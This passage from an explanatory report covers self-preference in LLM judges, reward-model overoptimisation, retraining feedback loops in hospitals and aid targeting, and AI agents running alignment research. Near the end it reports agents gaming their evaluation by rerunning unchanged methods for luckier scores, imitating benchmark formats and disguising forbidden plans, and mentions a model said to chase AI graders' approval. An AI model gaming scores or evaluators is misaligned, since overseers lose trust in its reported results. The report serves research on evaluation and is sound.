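Hiding models' names stops labels from directly affecting a judge, but anything in the text still might. Chae and colleagues also removed differences in wording by having judges score selections of ready-made sentences. Without labels, the judges did not favour their own selections on average, once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. About half the time, a simple classifier could still identify which of the ten models had made a selection, so a model's characteristic choices were not enough to make it favour them. However, the task had no right answers, so it could not reveal shared mistakes.

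Disguising the style of answers reduces the effect of inherited taste but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to change their style, formatting or wording while keeping the meaning. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, changing the style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For students of Llama and Gemini, neither change lowered it by more than about a quarter. They changed only one feature at a time, so changing several together might have worked better.

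Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected this to reduce self-preference more than swapping in synonyms had. Instead, judges became more likely to identify their own answers correctly and to prefer them when those answers were wrong. Familiarity cannot easily explain this, because the paraphrase should have made the rival's answer more predictable to the judge. Mahbub and Feng attribute the result to "shared belief", meaning that with no difference in style, the judge chose the answer it agreed with.

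Style still mattered when it favoured one answer and the judge agreed with the other. The researchers attached the judge's reasoning to the rival's right answer, and the rival's reasoning to the judge's wrong one. The three stronger judges then became more likely to choose the right answer, while the weaker ones tended to keep their original choice.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that rewording cannot completely eliminate self-preference, because that would require a judge to decide without relying on its own assessment of what is correct. They did not separately control for length, tone or persuasiveness, so these may have affected the results.

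Shared mistakes are therefore the cause most likely to remain when the models' names are hidden and their style is disguised. In the example of the 1,000 questions, rewording every answer would leave the sibling's scores at 72% for its relative and 52% for the unrelated model, because the sibling compares only the options the two models chose.

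## How large self-preference is once quality is held fixed

A model that judges its own answers may rate them highly because they are good. Researchers who want to measure self-preference must therefore separate it from quality and from the judge's general strictness. They have used several methods, and their results range from no self-preference to one judge passing its own faulty code 20 times as often as faulty code from unrelated models.

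### Two judges and two authors

Suppose that models A and B answer the same questions, and each then scores both sets of answers out of 10.

| | A's answers | B's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Judge B | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Both judges prefer A's answers, so A probably writes better ones. Judge A is also more generous, since it gives higher scores to both. Neither fact is evidence of self-preference. The only sign of it is that the gap is 3 points when A judges and 2 when B does. In symbols, the score that judge j gives to author a is

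$$M_{ja} = \mu + g_j + q_a + s_j\,\mathbf{1}[j=a]$$

where μ is a constant, $g_j$ is the judge's generosity, $q_a$ is the quality of the author's answers, and $s_j$ is the judge's self-preference, which counts only when judge and author are the same model. Subtracting one gap from the other removes generosity and quality:

$$(M_{AA}-M_{AB})-(M_{BA}-M_{BB}) = s_A+s_B$$

The 1-point result is the sum of two self-preferences. A's answers could be 2 points better, with A favouring itself by 1; 3 points better, with B favouring itself by 1; or 4 points better, with A underrating itself by 1 and B overrating itself by 2. The preference leakage score has the same limit, because it averages over two judges. Researchers need more judges, more authors or an outside measurement of quality to find out which judge is biased.

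### The same answer ranked by eight judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared different judges' ratings of the same answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering platform. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, in random order and with the models' names hidden. It scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

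For each answer, the researchers compared the rank from its own author with the average rank from the other seven judges:

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

Here $r_{kqj}$ is the rank judge k gives to model j's answer to question q. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive value means the author ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. Generosity cannot affect this measure, because every judge assigns the same eight ranks.

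On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than outside judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight favoured their own answers, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. The average places in the table's second and third columns follow from the win rates and overall ranks that Ansari and colleagues report.

| Judge | Place it gave its own answer | Place others gave that answer | Difference | Own-answer win rate | Score bias |
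|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | 73.7% | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 56.8% | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | 59.8% | −0.09 |
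| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

The win rate is the share of competing answers that a judge ranked below its own, so it reflects both self-preference and quality. Claude Opus 5 had a win rate of 99.4%, but outside judges also ranked it first overall. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers higher than any other judge did, but its low win rate of 30.2% hides this preference.

The score bias is the score a judge gave its own answer minus the average score from outside judges. It reflects both self-preference and how generously the judge scores in general. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, yet ranked them above almost all other answers. It probably scored every answer harshly, and its competitors' answers even more harshly.

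The rank measure also has a weakness, because it leaves strong models little room to show self-preference. Outside judges ranked Opus's answers 2.0 on average, so its largest possible difference was 1.0. Its actual difference was 0.97, so its self-preference may be stronger than its place in the table suggests.

Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so nobody yet knows whether Sol or the other seven judges are wrong about Sol's answers. But the eight judges cannot all be right. The places in a ranking of eight answers average 4.5, but the places the judges gave their own answers average 3.4, so they ranked their own answers about 1.1 places too high on average. The physicians' ratings could change only how much of that error belongs to each judge.

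### Names, criteria and relatives

The judges showed this self-preference even when the models' names were hidden. For 200 of the questions, they ranked the same answers again with the names shown. The average difference fell by 0.09 places (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15), from 1.24 to 1.15.

Labels did raise scores in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, but those labels explicitly identified a selection as the judge's own. Ansari and colleagues used product names as labels, which a model may not recognise as referring to itself.

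The effect persisted when judges ranked the answers to 100 questions on overall quality alone, with an average difference of 1.26 places, so the five criteria did not cause it either.

Judges also favoured their siblings. Judges from the same family ranked the family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This figure includes each model's ranking of its own answer, and the researchers say they cannot separate the two effects, but the averages allow a rough estimate. If the figure gives equal weight to both judges in a family, a judge raised its own answer by about 1.4 places and its sibling's by about 1.2, relative to judges from other families. The main figure of 1.22 would then slightly understate the gap between a model's ranking of its own answer and unrelated judges' ranking of it, because one of the seven other judges was always a sibling.

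Self-preference was about half as large in a second task, where the models played doctors in 200 simulated consultations. The average difference stayed between 0.53 and 0.62 places as the conversations grew from two turns to eight, with no clear trend. Qwen 3.5 122B's own-answer win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9% over the same range, because its consultations went from the best of the eight models' to the worst. Its difference in places fell much less, from 0.62 to 0.41.

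### The same judge with different authors

Judges differ in skill as well as in their relationship to the author. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. If its answers were the worst, skilled judges would place them at 8, and the rank measure would show a self-preference of 3.5 places without any favouritism. Random ranking cannot explain the results for Sol or Terra, which placed their own answers much closer to the top than 4.5, but it could explain some results for weak models.

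Roytburg and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the judge and replacing its inferior answer with another model's, as in their experiment with reading passages. Self-preference is then

$$\Delta s_J = s_J(\text{own answer}) - s_J(\text{substitute})$$

where $s_J$ is the probability that judge J prefers the answer to a rival's better one. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad should make the same mistake about both, and score zero.

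They repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 evaluations. Averaged over 50 combinations of judge and task, the judges gave their own inferior answers a 39% chance of being better than the rival's, and gave the substitutes about 34%. So about 5 of the 39 points were specific to the judge's own answers.

The paper's main result is that poor judgment explains 89.6% of measured self-preference. This is the average percentage reduction over the same 50 combinations, which exclude the tests on news summaries. The abstract could be read to mean that 89.6% remained after the comparison, but the introduction, results and conclusion all support a remainder of 10.4%.

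Their 51% is the share of results that remained statistically significant, and it matches 28 of the 54 combinations in their main table, counting those for news summaries. They also report that 44% of experiments should show no bias or a negative bias. In the main table, 21 combinations (39%) do, so the 44% may come from a finer division of the experiments.

The 89.6% reduction is an average, and individual judges varied widely around it. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65% chance, 23 points more than it gave the substitutes. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers 13 points less than it gave the substitutes. Negative results like this pull the average self-preference towards zero. Larger models often kept more of their self-preference, although some of these estimates rest on only a few dozen questions.

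The method also depends on how similar in quality the two inferior answers are. Both lost to the same rival, but one may have lost more narrowly. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it preferred the substitutes to its own by 18 to 23 points. The substitutes came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may have been better.

A substitute may also contain the same mistake as the judge's own answer, in which case subtracting it would remove one of the real causes of self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only substitutes with the same wrong answer and found similar but less certain results.

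### Human ratings as the standard

With an independent measurement of quality, researchers can estimate each judge's self-preference separately. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained annotators rate each one on qualities such as correctness, completeness and conciseness. The same nine models also rated the answers. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

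$$M = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j H + \gamma_j\,\mathbf{1}[\text{own}] + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{sibling}] + \varepsilon$$

H is the average human rating, $\delta_j$ is the judge's generosity, and $\beta_j$ is how closely the judge follows the human ratings. The last two coefficients measure how much a judge adds to the scores of its own answers (γ) and of answers from other models in its family (λ), compared with answers that people rated equally.

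GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also overrated answers from other models in their own family. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. That is small, but about the same size as the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

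Noise in the human ratings could produce an effect of this size. Suppose a judge has no self-preference and scores every answer exactly by its true quality. Suppose also that its own answers are 0.04 better than others' on average, and that half of the variation in human ratings within each group is noise. The noise halves the weight on human ratings in the regression, so the regression attributes only 0.02 of the difference to quality and the other 0.02 to self-preference.

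The same error would make models with poor answers appear to underrate themselves. That fits Llama 3 8B, one of the two weakest models in the study, but probably not GPT-3.5. Agreement among the annotators was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with ratings from models outside the judge's family. Those ratings are also noisy, so this check does not rule out the problem.

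### Models as the standard

Human ratings are expensive, so other researchers have used models to set the standard. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the DBG score as the difference between a judge's verdicts on its own answers and "gold" judgments of the same answers. If a judge prefers its own answer in 60% of comparisons and the gold judgments favour it in 45%, the score is 15 points. The gold judgments came from a majority vote of three models, and *Beyond the Surface* describes a human study that checked them.

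The DBG score corrects for answer quality but not for the judge's lack of skill. If a model's answers deserve to win 20% of comparisons and it judges by tossing a coin, its score will be 30 points. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the published data and found that a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters judged almost this way. It gave its own inferior answers a 49.8% chance of being better, and other models' inferior answers about 50%. Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance, 22.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.

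*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions on a 10-point scale. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer from such pairs, minus a baseline calculated without the judge's own answers. They found that more capable models were not generally less biased and were sometimes more so.

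Matching on noisy scores could contribute to that finding. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, twice the threshold for treating scores as equal. When a strong model and a weak one receive equal scores on a question, the strong model's answer is more likely to have been scored too low, and the weak model's too high. Because of this regression to the mean, the strong model's answer is slightly better on average. A strong judge that detected this difference would appear to favour itself, unless the baseline removed the effect.

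### Requirements that a program can check

Running a program shows whether it works, so nobody needs to rate the code. Pombal and colleagues asked 12 judges whether each program passed each test in a set, and compared the verdicts with the real results. The last column of the table shows how much a judge would raise its own reported pass rate over 5,685 tests by marking failures as passes, before subtracting any passes it marked as failures.

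| Judge | Own failures it passed | Unrelated models' failures it passed | Ratio | Points added to own pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% (128 of 337) | 1.9% | 20.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% (253 of 853) | 16.6% | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% (1,629 of 2,095) | 57.9% | 1.3 | 28.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6% (60 of 953) | 7.6% | 0.8 | 1.1 |

GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio, mostly because it was the most accurate judge and seldom passed other models' failures. It also failed few tests, so its wrong passes would add only 2.3 points to its reported pass rate. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio close to 1 but would overstate its own pass rate by nearly 29 points, because it passed most failures from any model. Maverick's leniency matters more to a company measuring how much of its model's code works, but GPT-5's self-preference also matters if the company wants a fair comparison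 with competitors' models.

GPT-5's ratio is atypical. The median ratio over the 12 judges was 1.44 for code, 1.07 for simple writing instructions that a program can check (such as avoiding commas) and about 1.02 for medical conversations. For the writing instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two.

GPT-5's failures might have been harder to spot than other models', because strong models tend to make subtle mistakes. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's (interval 3.1 to 12.8) and 12 times as likely as Qwen 3 235B's (6.5 to 39), though both intervals are wide. Like Roytburg and colleagues, they kept the judge fixed and varied the author, but here a large self-preference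 remained. The control is incomplete, because two programs can fail the same test in more or less obvious ways.

A program can't check medical conversations, so Pombal and colleagues used criteria written by people and took the majority vote of five models as the correct verdict. Relative to that vote, and after adjusting for how high each judge scores in general, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Llama 4 Maverick showed no clear bias in its own score.

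This reference was partly circular, because some of the judges being tested were among the five voters. One of them, the open model GPT-oss-120B, had a ratio of 1.00, which appeared to show no self-preference. When the researchers removed its vote from the reference, its ratio rose to 1.30.

### A null result for summaries

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and revised their summaries until nearly all were close to a tenth of the article's length. Four judges then compared the summaries in pairs. Only GPT-oss-120B both wrote and judged summaries. Its summaries won 55.1% of comparisons when it was the judge and 55.3% when the other three models judged. Across four versions of the test, the two figures differed by at most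 1.5 percentage points.

Ordinary disagreement between judges was much larger than self-preference. GPT-4o-mini, for example, gave Qwen's summaries a win rate 13 to 16 points above the other judges' average.

Zarei and colleagues caution that they tested only one model on its own work, equalised the lengths and had no human ratings. Their sample makes an effect of more than about 4 points unlikely but cannot exclude smaller ones. The choice of outside judges is also a limitation, because two of the three, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, come from OpenAI, which also made GPT-oss-120B. If judges favour models from the same developer almost as much as themselves, as the medical rankings suggest, most of the panel may have shared the preference the study was testing for.

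### Where the findings conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a judge accepts any confident answer, right or wrong. If researchers compare its verdicts on its own answers with stricter judges' verdicts on the same answers, it will appear to favour itself, because the stricter judges will reject wrong answers that it accepts. If they compare its verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on other models' answers, it will appear neutral, because it accepts everyone's wrong answers equally. Both results are correct, because the judge overrates its own answers but would do the same for any other model's.

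The sizes also can't be converted into one another. A shift of 1.22 places in a ranking could come from a tiny preference if the eight answers are nearly equal, or from a large one if they are far apart. The 0.02 points that Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimated could reverse the order of two models with close scores and change nothing else.

The results for code conflict. The judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested gave their own faulty programs at most 10 points more than the substitutes, while GPT-5 passed its own failures 36 points more often than those of unrelated models. Judges chose between two programs in the first case and gave a verdict on a single test in the second. But Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers to simple writing instructions.

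The age of the models is a more plausible explanation. Roytburg and colleagues mostly used models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 generations, while the largest effects in other studies come from newer OpenAI models. In their data, larger judges also tended to retain more self-preference. Their 89.6% figure therefore doesn't establish that current models have little self-preference.

Self-preference depends on the task, even for one model. GPT-oss-120B showed no self-preference with summaries of equal length, and little or none with medical conversations until the researchers removed its vote from the reference. With code, it was six times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models.

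Once physicians have rated the answers in the medical rankings, researchers could see whether Sol's answers deserve an average rank near 1.7 or near 4.7. For each judge, they could also find answers by other models that the physicians considered as poor as the judge's own, and check whether the judge was equally lenient towards both.

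## What changes when the loop is repeated

A biased judge that compares two finished models can give a wrong result, but it doesn't change either model. If a company trains its next model on the judge's scores, the bias also changes that model's answers, which then fit the bias more closely than the old model's did. Something similar happens when a hospital or an aid agency retrains a predictor on people whose outcomes its earlier predictions have changed.

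### Training against a judge

One common method, group relative policy optimisation, trains a language model in rounds. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a judge gives each answer a score $R_i$. (The judge is often a reward model, which developers train to predict people's ratings.) The method then calculates each answer's advantage over the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{SD}(R)}$$

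An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model writes the answers for the next round.

Subtracting the mean score removes the judge's general leniency, but not errors that differ between answers to the same prompt. If all the answers are equally good, those errors alone determine the advantages, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes them count as much as real differences would.

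Suppose an answer of x hundred words has a true quality of 4x − x², so the best length is 200 words. The judge used in training scores it 6x − x², which adds two undeserved points per hundred words. A related judge, which the company uses to measure progress, adds one undeserved point per hundred words. Training gradually moves the typical answer from 100 words to 300, the length that the training judge scores highest.

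| Typical length | Score used in training | Related judge's grade | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 150 words | 6.75 | 5.25 | 3.75 |
| 200 words | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 250 words | 8.75 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 300 words | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The training score, the related judge's score and quality all rise until the answers reach 200 words. After that, the training score keeps rising while quality falls. The final answers are no better than the first ones, but the related judge still scores them 2 points higher.

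When the judge picked the best of 16 answers in the earlier example, its score for the winner was too high, but the selection still improved quality. Training carries a greater risk because it changes what the model writes. The model can produce more and more of whatever the judge overrates, including answers unlike any the developers tested the judge on.

### Where true quality peaks

Gao and colleagues described this pattern, which they called overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In their experiments a "gold" reward model stood in for people, so they knew the true outcome at every stage. They trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimised language models against the imitations. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed the curve

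$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. The constants α and β depend on, among other things, the size of the imitation and how much data it learned from. The gain peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. For instance, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5. If the curve holds that far, the gain falls back to zero when d reaches 12.2, which is e times the distance to the peak.

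Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty raised the imitation's score at a given distance from that model but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation than smaller ones, but the gap between their two scores grew by a similar amount.

Some later methods train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits their results when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that a model can still exploit other overrated features after one is removed. However, GPT-4's verdicts would not reveal a decline caused by features that GPT-4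 also overrates.

A developer cannot find the peak by watching the training score, because that score rises both before and after it. A developer also cannot safely copy another's stopping point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that both the curve and its peak must depend on how many human comparisons were used to train the reward model.

### A case where people confirmed the gain

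Training against a learned score can still produce real improvements. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth trained three small language models to comment on short stories (*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The reward was the average of three reward models' scores, for identifying the story's main problem, being specific to the story, and suggesting useful changes. The reward models were trained on human ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback.

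The researchers then evaluated the results in three ways, some more independent of the training than others. The first reused the reward models, so a higher score mainly shows that the training worked as designed. The second used a majority vote of three larger language models from the same families as the trained ones (Gemma, Llama and Qwen). The third used human evaluators. The trained models outperformed strong alternatives, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in both the automatic and the human evaluation.

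The human evaluation is the best evidence that the feedback improved, but it also shows that the training score tracked people's opinions only loosely. On data similar to their training data, the three reward models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.54 to 0.87. In the new human evaluation, the correlation for overall constructiveness was 0.43. The two sets of human ratings covered different qualities, so optimisation may not have caused the drop. The correlation for a panel of LLM judges was slightly lower, at 0.38. People compared only finished models, so the evaluation shows that quality had risen by the end of training, but not whether it had peaked earlier.

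Users sometimes suspect that commercial models are overoptimised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra tends to do whatever an AI grader would score well, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and does not establish how OpenAI trained the model.

### Retraining on outcomes that the score has changed

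The second kind of loop can go wrong even if nobody uses a model to measure outcomes. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict each patient's risk of an emergency admission. Doctors act on the predictions, and fewer patients are admitted. The hospital then trains a new model on the latest records and replaces the old one. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when a hospital keeps doing this.

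Let h(s) be the risk that patients of a certain type face when doctors act on a score of s. If each new version predicts the latest records perfectly, the scores follow

$$S_{t+1} = h(S_t)$$

The first score, $S_0$, is the risk before any score existed. Because a higher score leads doctors to do more, h slopes downwards.

For example, these patients might have a 60% risk without extra care. In one hospital, each point of predicted risk prompts doctors to give enough extra care to lower the actual risk by half a point, so h(s) = 60 − 0.5s. In another, doctors give extra care only to patients with scores above 40%, which lowers their risk to 20%.

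| Version of the score | Care in proportion to the score | Care only above 40% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 30% | 20% |
| Third | 45% | 60% |
| Fourth | 37.5% | 20% |
| Fifth | 41.3% | 60% |
| Later versions | Settle at 40% | Keep alternating |

In the first hospital, the score ends up predicting the risk that remains after doctors respond to it. Doctors who see 40% provide enough care to bring the risk down to 40%. The score is then perfectly accurate, but patients are worse off than under the first version, when doctors saw 60% and brought the risk down to 30%. In the second hospital, the same kind of patient receives care only under alternate versions of the score.

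Liley and colleagues proved that there is exactly one value at which the scores could settle. If h falls by a point or more for each extra point of score at that value, scores that start anywhere else end up alternating between two values. If h falls gradually enough, the scores settle. In the first hospital, h falls by half a point for each extra point of score. The second hospital's cutoff is an extreme case of a steep fall.

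These results assume that each version uses only new patients' records. A hospital that kept older records could notice the alternation, but might struggle to tell it from a real change in patients' health.

The hospital's mistake is to treat the risk after extra care as the risk without it. An independent measurement of Y would not fix this, because the hospital already counts admissions correctly. The same mistake can also lead it to misjudge causes. If a score identifies a drug as dangerous and doctors stop prescribing it to high-risk patients, a new score fitted to the original prescriptions and the later admissions will understate the drug's danger.

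Retraining can also make a better model look worse. The first score in the example predicted 60%, but only 30% of patients were admitted, so it appears wrong by 30 percentage points even though it was right about untreated patients. Liley and colleagues showed that observed performance can fall while the fitting method improves, so a hospital might reject the better model. One remedy they discuss is to leave a random group of patients unscored, which preserves a record of the untreated risk but denies those patients the benefit of the score.

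### Retraining a welfare map on villages that received aid

An aid agency that retrains its map could make the same mistake. Suppose people in villages with thatched roofs consume $1.00 a day, and the agency pays villages with predicted consumption below $1.20. It can afford to pay only half of the thatched villages, and consumption in that half rises to $1.50 while the payments last. Surveyors visit all the thatched villages that year, and the agency trains a new map on the results.

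The roofs have not changed, so paid and unpaid villages look the same in the images. The new map predicts the average, $1.25, for every thatched village. All of them lose eligibility, including those that were never paid and still live on $1.00 a day. Consumption in the paid villages then falls back to $1.00. If the agency surveys again, the next map will make all the thatched villages eligible again.

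How serious this is depends on how long the gains last and whether they are visible. If families spend the money on metal roofs and stay better off, the map can distinguish their villages from the others and correctly show less need there. In Togo, the payments hardly changed proxy means test scores, so retraining the phone model on recipients' answers would probably have lowered its estimates of need very little.

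A different problem arises if the agency surveys only the villages it pays. Suppose the first map overstated the wealth of some fishing villages, so the agency did not pay them. Surveyors would never visit them, and the data for the next map would contain nothing to correct the error. The agency could retrain the model every year on more surveys and still exclude the same villages. To find such errors, it would need to survey some of the villages it does not pay.

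### AI agents that improve other models

Researchers have begun to let AI agents run a whole research loop, in which the agents propose a method, train a model, read its score and try again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and each team worked for up to 48 hours.

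For each fault, the agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks. A benchmark's result was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method closed:

$$c = \frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks but none on a third scored zero. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting the flaws of a single test.

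Language models did much of the grading, but not all of it.

| Measure | How it was graded | What it was used for |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety benchmarks | Fixed rules, an LLM judge or a grade for a whole conversation | The agents' target |
| Held-out safety benchmark | One of the same three ways | Choosing which leading method to test further |
| General ability tests | Known answers or fixed rules | Rejecting methods that did damage |
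| Petri, a simulated audit | Language models | Final test in the main experiments |
| Checks for cheating | Language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 | Excluding methods |

The method with the highest overall score beat the untrained model for all ten faults on the held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw. The selected methods also did better than the untrained models in almost every test in the Petri audits, which played no part in choosing methods. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, however, the improvement did not carry over to others. Using several different tests therefore appears to have protected against the kind of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues described.

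A method could still pass both the benchmarks and the audits without removing a subtle kind of deception if the LLM judges in both overlook it. The agents could not train a model on their own writing or on that of any stronger model. This rule made the problem less likely by limiting preference leakage, a judge's bias towards models that learned from models related to the judge.

The agents' best methods also beat experienced researchers' best ideas on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed any. Chen and colleagues caution that the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is too high on average. This effect, the optimizer's curse, could inflate it by up to about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. The 28 researchers also could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

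Some agents tried to exploit this noise. The checks identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and 26 of them involved rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. Other attempts involved imitating a benchmark's format in the training data or disguising a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the 2.4% includes only attempts that a model from the agents' own family confirmed as cheating, so it could omit tricks that such models fail to recognise.

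In another experiment, higher scores from an LLM judge did not consistently come with better results on an outside test, the Petri audits. Two additional agents could use only ideas that the judge rated as sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In the audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

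Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Because the agent was optimising for Petri, the 65% is weaker evidence of a general improvement than the audits in the main experiments, where the agents had optimised something else.

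### Models as judges of research ideas

Many of the harder questions in safety research have no benchmarks, unlike deception and sycophancy. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that research by AI agents could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. If one generation of models helps make the next one safe, such errors could leave developers confident in a wrong result, even if no model had tried to deceive them.

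*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge such research at an early stage. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote short proposals for safety projects, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least 2 points apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

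If the difference in value between the two proposals were the same in every pair, a judge that was right 60% of the time would achieve a fifth of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice, and one that was right 77% of the time would achieve just over half. Most of the other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The uncertainty for each of these other models is about 10 percentage points either way.

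According to Baig and colleagues' summary of the work, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. That sample is small, but an agent deciding how to tackle a given problem faces this kind of choice. Models seem to have erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

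How the proposals were produced may also have made the task harder for models. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, then graded them and kept 20. An agent running on the same model chose three of those, with some human feedback, and a judge model picked the best of ten rewrites of each. This selection may already have used much of the information a related judge could use to tell good proposals from bad, as happened with phone records in Togo. A judge that did poorly on these proposals might do better on unfiltered ones.

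The researchers' preferences are not the true outcome either, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful findings. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. They had about 18 minutes to read and score three proposals, and a reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% therefore measures how often researchers agree on relatively clear cases, and they might pick good projects more or less often than that.

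## Testing whether measurement errors depend on the decision

An agency can first check its own records for shared error, which takes a few days. It can then run statistical tests on data it already has, and finally pay for new independent measurements. The first two steps can reveal particular faults, but the agency needs independent measurements to learn how far those faults distort an estimated effect.

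### Tracing where the two numbers come from

The cheapest check is to list the inputs, labels, training data and parent models behind S and M, and mark what they share. An agency that chose villages with one map and measured their progress with another might write this:

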